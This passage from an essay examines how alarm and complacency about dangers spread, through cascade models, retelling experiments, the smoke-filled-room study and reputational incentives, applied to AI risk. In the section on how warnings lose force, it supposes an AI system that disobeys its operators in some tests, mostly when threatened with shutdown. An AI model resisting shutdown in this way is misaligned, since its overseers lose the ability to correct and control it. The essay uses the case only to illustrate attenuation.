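The effect is larger if people notice warnings but ignore silences entirely. Suppose ten people in the cautious group are considering a danger that does not exist. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them receives a false signal of danger and speaks up, and everyone who then hears the warning will repeat it.

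But people can also read too much into silence. In the demanding group, silence is not evidence of anything because everyone would be silent either way. Someone who mistakes each silence for a reassuring signal would lower their estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 1 in 43,000 after ten silences, even though nobody had found a reason to think it safe. Misreading silence can therefore lead people in a group with a high threshold for warning to dismiss the danger confidently, whereas a group that is quick to warn tends towards alarm when silence goes unseen.

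People would avoid both problems if they stated probabilities. The first member of the demanding group would then say either 20.6 or 4.5 per cent, and everybody else could tell which signal that person had received. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that cascades do not occur if people's actions always respond at least slightly to their private evidence.

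Adding a middle option can make learning worse, though. In the survey's example, people start at 50 per cent, have signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, and receive a penalty equal to the square of their error. If they can answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows their signal and expects a penalty of 0.3. If they can also answer 0.5, that answer has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so the first person chooses it with either signal. Everyone else does the same, and nobody learns anything. With five evenly spaced answers, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. In a debate about danger, "it is too early to tell" could be such a middle answer.

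Differences between people can also help them learn from each other. *Social learning with private and common values*, by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers, shows that when people's payoffs depend partly on private preferences, then under weak conditions the choices of a large enough number of people always reveal the truth. A few people with a threshold of 15 per cent would warn after a worrying signal and stay silent after a reassuring one, so the demanding group would be much better informed if its members knew whose thresholds were low.

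### When people can wait

People in the basic model must choose when their turn comes, but someone worried about a danger can usually wait to see whether anyone else speaks first. Bikhchandani and his co-authors noted in 1992 that if people can wait, they all have some incentive to let others decide first and learn from the result.

Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale analysed this problem in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994). In their model, some people have an opportunity to invest, and the more people who have one, the better the investment is likely to be. Nobody can see how many others have the opportunity, but anyone can wait and count how many invest. Waiting is costly because it delays the profit. Each person would do better to wait if everyone else were about to invest, but would learn nothing by waiting if everyone else waited too, so in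 equilibrium each person invests now with some probability and otherwise waits. If few happen to invest in one period, the rest become pessimistic and investment can stop altogether, even when the opportunity is good.

Worried people who are waiting for one another to give a warning look just like people who are not worried. Whether that favours dismissal depends on what happens while everyone waits. Waiting has the same effect as dismissal if a technology goes ahead unless somebody objects, but it has the same effect as caution if a product, such as a new drug, stays off the market until somebody vouches for it.

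In *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom After the Fact* (1994), Andrew Caplin and John Leahy described how a long calm can end suddenly. Firms in their model have begun a project and receive private news about its prospects. Stopping is costly, so a firm with some bad news carries on, and its rivals see only that it is still working. Eventually the firms with the most bad news stop. The others infer from how many stop how bad the prospects are, and if they are bad the rest stop too. Afterwards it seems obvious that the project was doomed, although no firm had enough evidence to know this beforehand.

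The demanding group would behave in much the same way if its members received a new private signal each year. One or two worrying signals would not make anybody speak, so the first two years would be silent whether or not the danger was real. In the third year, anyone with three worrying signals would put the probability of danger at 58.5 per cent and warn the others. In a group of 100, about 34 people would warn if the danger was real and about three if it wasn't, so everyone could tell almost at once which was true. A sudden wave of alarm can therefore occur because many people have been privately accumulating evidence and a few of them cross their threshold at the same time, rather than because of panic.

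### When public evidence breaks a cascade

In the model, a little public evidence can be enough to break a cascade. In the cautious group's alarm cascade, a million people may be repeating a warning based on one person's signal. If a public study as reliable as one private signal finds no danger, the odds return to 1/9 and people start using their own evidence again. A worrying study can break the same group's dismissal cascade just as easily.

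The demanding group's silence is much harder to break. After one worrying public study, a person who also has a worrying private signal puts the probability of danger at only 37.7 per cent and stays silent. After two such studies, that person would put it at 58.5 per cent and speak. But the next person may have a wrongly reassuring private signal and stay silent, which is enough to return the group to permanent silence. Even after two such studies, if the danger is real, the group has a 38.0 per cent chance of ending up dismissing it. This silence results from a low prior and a high threshold, so the usual claim that cascades are fragile doesn't apply to it. That claim is about beliefs that people hold because of one another's choices.

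A steady flow of public evidence is more likely than a single study to lead a group to the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered an evenly balanced group of 1,000 whose signals are right 75 per cent of the time. They calculated that the group ends up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time without public evidence, 86 per cent with an average of one public signal, and 98 per cent with an average of ten. They also proved that a group which keeps receiving independent public signals will eventually settle on the right answer.

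Early public evidence can do harm, however. If the first report is slightly more reliable than each person's private signal, everyone follows it and nobody reveals their own evidence. An expert who speaks first can have the same effect. According to the 2021 survey, judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

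Cascades can also break because people suspect that the facts have changed. In one of the 1992 calculations, there is a 5 per cent chance that the right choice changes after the first 100 people have chosen. The chance that the group's behaviour reverses is more than 9.35 per cent, because the possibility of a change makes people consult their own signals again, and some of these are wrong. AI technology keeps changing, so opinion about its danger could change more often than the danger itself.

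People who ignore the crowd can also correct it. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied the evenly balanced group with a few people who always follow their own signal. Nobody knows who these people are, but the others can learn from how often someone goes against the crowd. If such people become rarer at the right rate as the line gets longer, the chance of error falls towards zero. When signals are right 70 per cent of the time, the best long-run policy has about 1 person in 42 ignoring the crowd at around the thousandth place in line, where the chance of error is about 0.7 per cent. If such people become rarer too quickly, wrong cascades can last forever.

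### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose at random between two urns that held balls of two colours in different proportions. Each of six participants privately saw a ball drawn from the chosen urn and then publicly guessed which urn it was. The ball's colour indicated the correct urn two times in three, and participants earned money for guessing correctly.

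Cascades did form, but they broke more often than the theory predicts. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues) re-examined 45 of these sequences and found that 64 per cent had an unbroken cascade and 27 per cent had one that broke. Participants whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time. *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001) repeated the experiment with sequences of ten people, and 62 per cent of the sequences had an unbroken cascade.

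Six or ten people may be too few to show whether a cascade will last, so Goeree and his co-authors ran sequences of 20 and 40 students in California. In theory, almost every sequence should have ended in a permanent cascade, but only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones contained a cascade that formed and never broke. Most sequences had several cascades that formed and then collapsed.

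The breaks were informative, because 84 per cent of the people who broke a cascade had a signal that contradicted it. The next cascade was right more than 21 per cent of the time after a wrong one broke, but wrong less than 6 per cent of the time after a right one broke. Wrong cascades were also shorter on average. Goeree and colleagues explained these results with a theory in which people sometimes choose the worse option, more often when they would lose little by it. In this theory every choice reveals at least a little about the person's signal, so the group eventually learns the truth.

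Unbroken cascades were much more common when signals were more accurate. They occurred in 5 of 172 sequences when signals were right 5 times in 9, in 20 of 150 when signals were right 2 times in 3, and in 28 of 30 when signals were right 3 times in 4. People go against the crowd more often when everyone's evidence is poor because they have little to lose by doing so. This suggests that cascades last longest on subjects where individuals are fairly well informed, though the last figure comes from a single extra session.

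These experiments are good evidence that groups can correct themselves, but they cannot show whether people learn to be alarmed more easily than they learn to be dismissive. The two urns were equally likely and a correct guess earned the same for either, so participants were in the same position as the evenly balanced group. An experiment on the other two groups would need to make one urn rare and penalise one kind of mistake more heavily. The theory that explains the laboratory results also gives some reason to expect the demanding group to correct itself more slowly, because someone in that group who warned after one worrying signal would be acting on a probability of 20.6 per cent, a more serious mistake than those that broke most cascades in the laboratory.

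### How well the model fits debate about AI

Debate about AI differs from the model in ways that both help and hinder learning. Many participants publish their reasons as well as their conclusions. If everyone could see and assess all the evidence, beliefs would become more and more accurate and no informational cascade would form. But most people cannot check a technical argument, so they see a well-known researcher's opinion much as people in the model see a choice, without the signal behind it. People also speak more than once, have different priors and thresholds, and may face penalties for speaking that the model leaves out.

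The assumption that signals are independent fits AI poorly, because people who comment on it often use the same few systems and read the same test results. A misleading result can therefore mislead many of them at once. If all the members of the evenly balanced group had the same signal, they would be wrong 30 per cent of the time instead of 15.5 per cent. They would also be overconfident. After two matching opinions, they would think they were 84.5 per cent likely to be right when the true figure was 70 per cent.

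When members of the cautious group share the same evidence, the chance of a false alarm falls from 38.0 to 30 per cent, but the chance of false dismissal rises from 11.4 to 30 per cent. This group normally avoids false dismissal because the second person can correct the first, which is impossible if both have the same evidence. Groups that rely on cautious members to catch mistakes therefore need those members to have separate sources. More public evidence may not help either, because the proof that it leads to the right answer assumes that each finding is independent of the others.

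Clear feedback is also harder to get for AI risk. In the laboratory, the experimenters revealed the correct urn after every round. At Love Canal, researchers could eventually examine birth records and stored blood. Smaller failures of AI systems provide some feedback, but people can disagree about what they imply for the gravest forecasts, such as a permanent loss of control. If one of those forecasts came true, it would settle the question, but too late for anyone to use the answer.

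A year without a disaster is weak evidence of safety if a real danger would rarely cause one in any given year. Suppose a real danger would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. Each year without one then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.98, so ten such years lower a probability of 10 per cent only to about 8.3 per cent. Someone who instead treated each of those years as a reassuring signal that is right 70 per cent of the time would lower it to about 1 in 43,000.

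Mistaken alarm can also go uncorrected. If people take precautions and no disaster follows, they may conclude that the precautions worked, even if there was never any danger. The absence of a disaster would then fit both alarm and dismissal, so either group could be wrong for years without learning it.

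## Whether reassurance spreads as easily as fear

In the mathematical model of cascades, warnings and reassurances are equally easy to pass on. Many people would expect warnings to spread more easily, since people talk more about plane crashes than safe landings. The psychologist Thomas Hills made a general version of this claim in a University of Warwick (2018) announcement of one of his experiments: "Society is an amplifier for risk." If he is right, alarm gains a little on reassurance every time one person talks to another.

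In experiments, people who retell a story tend to keep its alarming parts and leave out its comforting ones. But a group that starts out calm can filter out warnings, and calm can spread without anyone saying anything.

### What survives retelling

Psychologists study retelling with a version of the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people who discussed triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed and about which they knew almost nothing. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views, then discussed triclosan with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers counted how many statements in each conversation presented triclosan as dangerous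 and how many presented it as safe.

Most of the information soon disappeared. In one chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and only three reached the last, all three distorted. Reassuring statements disappeared fastest. According to the curves that Moussaïd and his co-authors fitted to their data, about 24 per cent of the alarming statements were left by the tenth person, but only 11 per cent of the reassuring ones. A chain that began with ten of each would end with an average of 2.4 alarming statements and 1.1 reassuring ones, so the alarming share would rise from half to about 69 per cent.

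Part of this drift came from what the participants already believed. More worried people tended to drop reassuring statements, and less worried people tended to drop alarming ones, though the correlation was weak. The participants were also fairly worried at the start, rating chemicals in food and cosmetics 0.65 on average on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). A calmer group might have produced less alarming messages.

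Moussaïd and colleagues explored this possibility with a computer simulation. Each simulated listener moves part of the way from their initial opinion towards the message they hear, then alters the message to fit their new opinion. In the experiment, people moved about 45 per cent of the way. Someone who starts at 0.2 and hears a message that is 60 per cent alarming would therefore move to 0.2 + 0.45 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.38. They are more worried than before but still fairly calm, so they are more likely to remove an alarming statement than to add one. After passing through enough people like this, the message becomes reassuring. In the simulations, like-minded groups eventually turned a message towards their own starting view, even if the message had originally contradicted it. A neutral group could drift either way by chance.

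A message can also become more alarming without making people more worried. In the triclosan experiment, someone who heard a message as alarming as their initial opinion typically ended up 0.14 lower on the scale. By the same calculation, a participant who started at the average of 0.65 would have become more worried only if about 96 per cent of the judgements they heard were alarming. The first questionnaire asked about chemicals in general and the second about triclosan, so this comparison is rough. Participants may have thought triclosan less dangerous than other chemicals.

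In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) asked whether dread makes the drift stronger. Psychologists use "dread" for the fear of dangers that seem uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic. The experiment had 154 participants in 14 chains, half of them writing about nuclear energy and half about food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Overall, 74 per cent of participants' statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives.

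The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends, which weakens the evidence that dread had an effect. Participants' own estimates of the danger also rose by similar amounts for both topics. The gravest forecasts about AI describe something dreadful, but this experiment doesn't show that alarm would build faster in messages about them than in messages about milder dangers.

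Jagiello and Hills also tested whether balanced information could correct a one-sided message. They split each chain at the sixth person, and in one branch that person read the original articles as well as the latest message. Those who read the articles distorted 20 per cent of the statements they passed on, compared with 61 per cent in the other branch, but their messages were not significantly less negative. However, 14 chains may have been too few to detect a modest improvement. The result is also weak evidence about the reverse case, in which a message has become too reassuring and someone reintroduces the warnings.

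Other experiments have found a preference for bad news in stories that were not about risk. In *The sky is falling* (2017), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story along 92 chains of four people. Unpleasant events survived better than pleasant ones, and people increasingly gave ambiguous events an unpleasant meaning. Making participants more anxious beforehand did not strengthen the effect. Piers Kelly suggested in an online discussion of the paper (Cognition and Culture, *The sky is falling*, 2017) that people might favour unpleasant events because they were retelling fiction, which needs a problem to be interesting. They might have been more willing to pass on dull facts if they had thought the story was true.

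Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, later tested the preference for bad news in a larger study whose methods and predictions he had registered in advance. In 360 chains of three people, participants rewrote short stories as if telling them to a friend. Some chains received a story with a negative or threatening detail, and others a neutral version. People retained more of the story when it contained a negative or threatening detail. So the preference looks real in retelling, but Acerbi compared bad news with neutral news, not with reassurance.

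### What people choose to pass on

Participants in these chains had to pass something on, whereas people outside the laboratory can keep a story to themselves or share a link without remembering what it says. When Acerbi asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same stories on social media, they favoured the negative version over the neutral one but showed no significant preference for the threatening one. They were willing to share only 27 per cent of the stories anonymously and 18 per cent with friends. Threatening details may therefore help a story mainly by making it easier to remember, which matters less when people can forward the original.

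Other studies have conflicting findings on whether people share negative or positive news more. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* describes research by Joe Watson and colleagues in which people shared negative news articles more. But in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (2018), participants more often chose to pass on pleasant, low-key stories than upsetting ones about threats and social interactions. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* cites a three-month study by Berger and Milkman in which the most-shared *New York Times* articles were mostly positive.

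Bad news is also easy to confuse with alarm. The claim "these campaigners are lying to you about this chemical" is unpleasant, but it is reassuring about the chemical. In a debate about AI, someone can dismiss the danger by accusing worried researchers of dishonesty, or by predicting that regulation will ruin the economy. If people prefer to pass on bad news, that preference could help spread both these messages and warnings about AI. The triclosan experiment avoids this problem because its researchers classified statements by whether they presented the chemical as dangerous or safe, but most experiments on negative stories do not avoid it.

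In studies of ordinary conversation, alarm has at most a modest advantage over reassurance. Perlstein (2026), in *Making sense of risk together*, reviewed 60 studies of how talking about a danger relates to people's sense of risk. People who talked more perceived more risk in 32 studies and less in 12, while the other 16 found no significant relationship. Only three were experiments, so the relationship may often arise because people who are already worried talk more about the danger.

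### Vivid reasons to relax

People remember false alarms as well as disasters. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The prediction was so terrible that people remember both it and its failure, which anyone can cite in a sentence to dismiss a new warning.

Some warnings that people remember as false alarms may have been correct. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits and might have failed at the turn of the century. Most people saw little go wrong on 1 January and had never seen the repairs, so they could easily remember the warning as foolish, whether or not the repairs had prevented serious failures. People who oppose later precautions can then cite a successful one as a false alarm.

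AI has produced its own reassuring examples. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November without any obvious catastrophe. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised users to put glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. An answer like that makes it easy to picture AI as stupid and harder to picture it as dangerous. That impression can last after the fault is fixed, because correct answers give people nothing to laugh about. But a foolish error can also support alarm among people thinking about a hospital or an army that relies on the same technology.

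The gravest forecasts are much harder to picture, because nobody has seen people permanently lose control of an AI system. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes attempts to overcome a similar difficulty with other risks, in experiments on science funding (1,007 people) and attacks on satellites (894 people). Participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different government policies. In both experiments, this made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

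The stories had less consistent effects on what people wanted governments to do. Compared with the expert's story, they changed attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. So people can come to feel that an unfamiliar danger is close without changing their policy views much. Dangers without precedent still start at a disadvantage, because someone has to make them vivid, whereas a plane crash is already vivid.

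### The smoke-filled room

Inaction can spread without any message. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. They waited six minutes to see whether anyone would report it. Of 24 students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, and half of the 24 did so within two minutes of noticing it.

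Other students sat with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters. These two glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one student in ten reported the smoke. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working on the questionnaire.

Latané and Darley also put students in groups of three, none of whom knew about the experiment. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, or 38 per cent. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, all three would have stayed silent in 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6 per cent, of groups, and about 98 per cent of groups would have reported it.

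Afterwards, students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Some had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. This fits an informational cascade towards calm, in which each student looks composed while trying to work out what is happening, and the others take that composure as a sign that nothing is wrong. A common alternative explanation, that people in a group leave the responsibility to someone else, probably accounts for some of the silence in emergencies where a stranger needs help. It fits less well here because the students were in the smoke themselves and could see that nobody had left to report it.

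Merely thinking of other people may also slow the recognition of danger. Stolle and Huang (2024), in *The Mere Reminder of Others*, showed 85 people photographs of landscapes and city scenes, some with a fire, and gave them 1.5 seconds to judge whether each scene was dangerous. A statistical model of their reaction times indicated that they gathered evidence of danger more slowly when they had just seen pictures of faces. The task differs greatly from a public debate, but the result suggests that people may respond more slowly even without seeing others react calmly.

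The smoke experiment cannot show that calm is more contagious than panic, because it was small and had no condition in which confederates panicked over harmless steam. The presence of others also matters less when an emergency is plainly dangerous, and in some such cases it doesn't reduce helping at all. The effect is most relevant to dangers that people find ambiguous, as many found COVID-19 in early 2020. Many people still find the danger from AI ambiguous, and they can see colleagues using the technology every day without apparent concern, though those colleagues may never have considered the most serious forecasts.

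### How warnings lose force

A society can also fail to react because the people who pass on a warning weaken it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson and colleagues, calls this weakening "attenuation". The paper set out a framework to explain why some small risks cause great concern and some large ones cause little. Despite its name, the framework covers attenuation as well as amplification, a point that *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025) still stresses.

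In their account, information about a danger passes through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, journalists and groups of friends. Each station selects part of the information, simplifies it, interprets it according to its own values and passes on the result. Public reactions can then have wider effects, such as lawsuits, lost sales or demands for regulation, which also become news.

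Suppose researchers find that an AI system disobeys its operators in 3 per cent of tests, mostly when they threaten to shut it down. A company's summary might call the behaviour rare. A journalist might mention it near the end of an article about the system's new abilities, and a reader might remember only that the company had tested the system. The warning would be lost even though nobody lied, copied anyone's opinion or feared for their reputation.

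Attenuation can become part of a cascade, though it isn't one by itself. If readers are unconcerned, editors have less reason to publish new findings and politicians have less reason to fund more research. Fewer findings then reach the public, which makes the lack of concern seem justified. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, is a standard example of a danger that gets too little attention. It has no smell or colour, and there is usually no company to blame, so its victims rarely make the news.

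### Experiments with messages about AI

Recent experiments show that warnings about AI can change people's minds, at least for a while. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Most read neutral explanations, and it made little difference whether these described AI in human terms. But 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. These articles changed their views substantially. They also began to use more human terms when they wrote about a chatbot, so an alarming message may change how its readers describe AI to others.

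An audience at Harvard University also became more worried after a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) from AI. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of this risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, assuming people developed advanced AI unimpeded. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very concerned, so a similar event might affect the wider public differently.

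People who know a field appear less likely to change their minds about its risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about AI safety showed only a slight trend towards greater concern, too small to establish that the articles had any effect. Jagiello and Hills found that participants who knew more about nuclear energy or food additives changed their minds less. Knowledge may protect people from exaggerated warnings and also make them slower to accept sound ones.

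Alarm about catastrophe does not seem to reduce other worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about the harm AI already does. This counts against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. Newspapers and governments may still have to choose among dangers, since their space and money are limited.

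These experiments measure persuasion more than spread, because participants did not pass the messages along a chain. Hou and colleagues also had no group that read equally forceful articles arguing that the danger was negligible. A better test would give matched warnings and reassurances about AI to groups that start out calm and groups that start out worried, and have them retell the messages. In the calm groups, warnings should survive retelling better if alarm has a general advantage, while reassurance should survive better if people mainly fit messages to their existing views.

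### Starting a cascade and keeping it going

Alarm has an advantage over reassurance in retelling, and this matters most when a new danger first becomes news and few people have a settled opinion. The effects that favour dismissal often prevent an alarm cascade from starting, and some also help people stay calm.

| Effect | Direction it favours | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| People retain alarming details when they retell a story | Alarm | At the start |
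| People alter messages to fit their own views | Whichever view the group already holds | Once a view is common |
| People remember false alarms and foolish errors | Mostly dismissal | When someone gives a new warning |
| People struggle to picture a danger without precedent | Dismissal | Before an alarm cascade can start |
| People take one another's inaction as a sign of safety | Dismissal | At the start and afterwards |
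| Agencies, journalists and others weaken warnings | Dismissal | Before warnings reach the public, and afterwards if research and coverage decline |

Alarm is harder to sustain by retelling alone. Even in the triclosan chains, about three-quarters of the alarming statements disappeared by the tenth person. A lasting alarm cascade therefore needs new events or people who keep the old ones in the news, as Lois Gibbs did at Love Canal. A complacency cascade depends less on either, because everyone who carries on as usual gives the next person another reason to think nothing is wrong.

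But calm that depends on other people's inaction is as fragile as other informational cascades. If one student had left the smoke-filled room to find help, the others would have lost their main reason for staying.

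## The price of seeming alarmist and the price of seeming naive

A student who left the smoke-filled room to fetch help would have looked foolish if the smoke was only steam, but one who told the others to stay put would have looked much worse if there was a fire. People who speak publicly about a danger face the same two risks, and the relative size of those risks determines whether concern for reputation pushes a group towards alarm or calm.

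People who wrongly reassure others are usually blamed more harshly than people who give a false warning. But those who warn are usually more likely to be blamed, because most possible dangers never lead to disaster. Which matters more depends largely on who is listening and how many others have said the same thing. Forecasts of human extinction are a special case, because if they came true, nobody would be left to blame the people who had been reassuring.

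### Four outcomes

Someone who must either warn people about a danger or reassure them can be wrong in two ways. They can reassure people before a disaster or warn them of one that never comes.

Let q be the chance that harm occurs while the speaker's reputation still matters. Let n be the later cost to the speaker of having wrongly reassured people, and so seeming naive. Let a be the later cost of having wrongly warned them, and so seeming alarmist. Either statement may also have an immediate social cost, such as a colleague's sneer, whatever happens afterwards. Call this s_r for reassuring and s_w for warning. Someone who cared only about reputation would warn if

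q·n + s_r > (1 − q)·a + s_w

The left side is the expected penalty for reassuring people, and the right side is the expected penalty for warning them. Most people also care about the truth and possible victims, so the formula describes the pressure on them and not necessarily what they will do.

Suppose a danger has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm, the penalty for seeming alarmist (a) is 1, and neither warning nor reassurance carries an immediate penalty. Warning then has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. If the penalty for seeming naive (n) is 10, reassurance has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, so it is safer for the speaker. If n is 30, the expected penalty for reassurance is 1.5, and warning is safer.

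The two are equal when n is 19. The cautious group in the cascade model also used a ratio of 19 to 1, but its members compared the harm each mistake would do to everyone. Here the ratio compares only the harm to the speaker, and the two ratios can differ widely. Someone might think it right to warn people of any danger with a probability above 1 per cent. If n is 10, warning is better for their reputation only above 9.1 per cent, so between those figures they have a reason to hide their concern. If someone else thinks a warning is justified only above 20 per cent, and n is 30, warning is better for their reputation above 3.2 per cent. They have a reason to sound more worried than they are when the probability is between 3.2 and 20 per cent.

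Immediate penalties can easily reverse these results. If n is 30 but colleagues ridicule anyone who gives a warning, a penalty of 1, the total penalty for warning is 1.95 and reassurance is safer again. If n is 10 but colleagues treat reassurance as callous, also a penalty of 1, the total for reassurance is 1.5 and warning is safer. At a probability of 5 per cent, one unit of certain ridicule today equals 20 units of possible blame after a disaster. When a danger is unlikely, mild disapproval from people nearby can therefore outweigh the prospect of severe blame later.

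A reputational cascade can start this way in either direction. As more people in a group sound calm, s_w rises and the next worried person has more reason to keep quiet. Doubters likewise have more reason to keep quiet as more people sound alarmed, because s_r rises.

### Silence and hedging

Instead of warning or reassuring others, most people can say nothing, or say that the danger is uncertain and needs more research. The table adds these options to the example in which n is 30. The penalties for silence and hedging are invented, but they are based on the assumption that people blame someone who promised safety more than a silent bystander, and only slightly more than a silent safety official.

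| Choice | Cost if harm follows | Cost if no harm follows | Expected cost at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Reassure | 30 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Hedge | 6 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Stay silent as a bystander | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Stay silent as a safety official | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |

The bystander stays silent and the official hedges, so neither gives a warning, even though warning is safer than reassurance for both. Heavy blame for wrong reassurance may therefore stop people from promising safety without making them more likely to raise the alarm.

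Silence can hide doubt, as it did at Love Canal, but when a subject is new and few people mention it, silence usually favours dismissal. Hedging hides what each expert has found, as the middle option does in the cascade model.

### When nobody is left to assign blame

The probability q includes only harm that leaves people able to assign blame. For a researcher who thinks advanced AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction and no chance of causing a smaller disaster, q is zero. If she reassures people and is wrong, nobody will be left to blame her. If she warns them, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone survives and some of them remember her as an alarmist. With no immediate penalties, warning has an expected penalty of 0.9 and reassurance has none, however large n is.

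The result would be the same if she thought extinction 50 per cent likely, although the expected penalty for warning would fall to 0.5. She also could not expect credit for a correct warning. Less extreme dangers can have a similar effect if the harm would come after the speaker has retired or died.

The possibility of smaller disasters could restore some of the pressure. If the researcher also sees a 5 per cent chance of a serious disaster that people would survive, and n is 30, reassurance has an expected penalty of 1.5. The expected penalty for warning is 0.85, because that is now the chance that no harm occurs. Someone who expects AI to do limited damage before it can do unlimited damage therefore has more reason to be careful about promising safety.

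People who give a wrong warning may also suffer little for it later. Paul Ehrlich predicted that mass starvation would come in the 1970s, so by 1980 anyone could see that he was wrong. A warning that AI might eventually kill everyone has no such deadline, so the passing of any particular year can't prove it false, though critics may still lose patience with people who keep repeating it.

With extinction, then, n has little effect and a may also be small, which would leave s_r and s_w to determine what people say. Researchers' public statements about the gravest forecasts may therefore depend heavily on what the people around them already think. That would favour dismissal in some places and alarm in others.

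### Shared blame

People usually suffer less for a mistake that everyone else makes too than for one they make alone. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that for this reason managers may copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain the reasoning in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment, and neither they nor their employers know whether either manager is able. Able managers receive the same real evidence, which can still mislead them, while the others receive random noise.

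Two able managers would have seen the same evidence, so if the two managers choose differently, at least one of them lacks ability. If they make the same choice and it turns out to be wrong, their employers may conclude that both are able and were misled by the evidence.

An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each manager has a 50 per cent chance of being able, the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail, and able managers' evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that employers assume each manager acted on her own evidence. They would then estimate the second manager's chance of being able as follows.

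| Result | Chance that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Both managers are right | 65% |
| Only the second manager is right | 53% |
| Both managers are wrong | 46% |
| Only the second manager is wrong | 13% |

A manager who is wrong along with others is rated almost as highly as one who is right alone. If the second manager's evidence contradicts the first manager's choice, each of them is equally likely to be right. The second manager's rating would then average 33 per cent if she followed her own evidence and 56 per cent if she copied the first manager. If her employers realise that she would copy him whatever her evidence, they learn nothing from her choice and her rating stays at 50 per cent, which is still better than 33.

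People who reassure the public get the same protection. If every other expert has also been reassuring, an expert who turns out to be wrong can say that nobody saw the disaster coming. In the earlier example, n was 30 and warning was safer than reassurance. Suppose this excuse cuts n to 9. Reassurance then has an expected loss of 0.45, against 0.95 for a warning, so it becomes the safer choice again.

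Shared blame can protect alarmists just as well. Suppose n is 10, so that reassurance is safer for someone speaking alone, with an expected loss of 0.5. If everyone else has given a warning, a false alarm embarrasses each person less. Cutting a from 1 to 0.3 would reduce the expected loss from a warning to 0.285, and a person who privately doubted the danger would do better to join in. Shared blame therefore favours whichever opinion is already common.

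Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required able people to share the same evidence. In a comment of the same title, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it generally occurs even if everyone's evidence is separate. Suppose an investment is slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. The first manager has encouraging evidence and invests. The second has discouraging evidence of the same strength. The two cancel out, so success is again slightly more likely than failure. The second manager wants to make the choice that will probably prove right, so she invests despite her evidence.

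This reasoning does favour dismissing unlikely dangers. If people admire experts simply for being right, n and a are equal. Without immediate penalties, an expert should then predict harm only if it is more likely than not. An expert who thought a catastrophe 20 per cent likely would do best to predict that it won't happen, even if nobody disliked alarmists. The experts would then behave like the demanding group in the cascade model, whose members never raised the alarm. They could avoid this by stating probabilities, as long as their audience didn't treat "20 per cent" as a failed prediction whenever no catastrophe followed.

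### Reputational insurance

An official may also warn of a danger she doesn't believe in. Kuran and Sunstein describe one who thinks a waste spill is harmless but expresses concern anyway, in case people later decide it is harmful and call her "weak on the environment". They call this reputational insurance. It protects her against pressure that may never come. But if the spill does prove harmless, she cannot claim to have been among the first to realise it.

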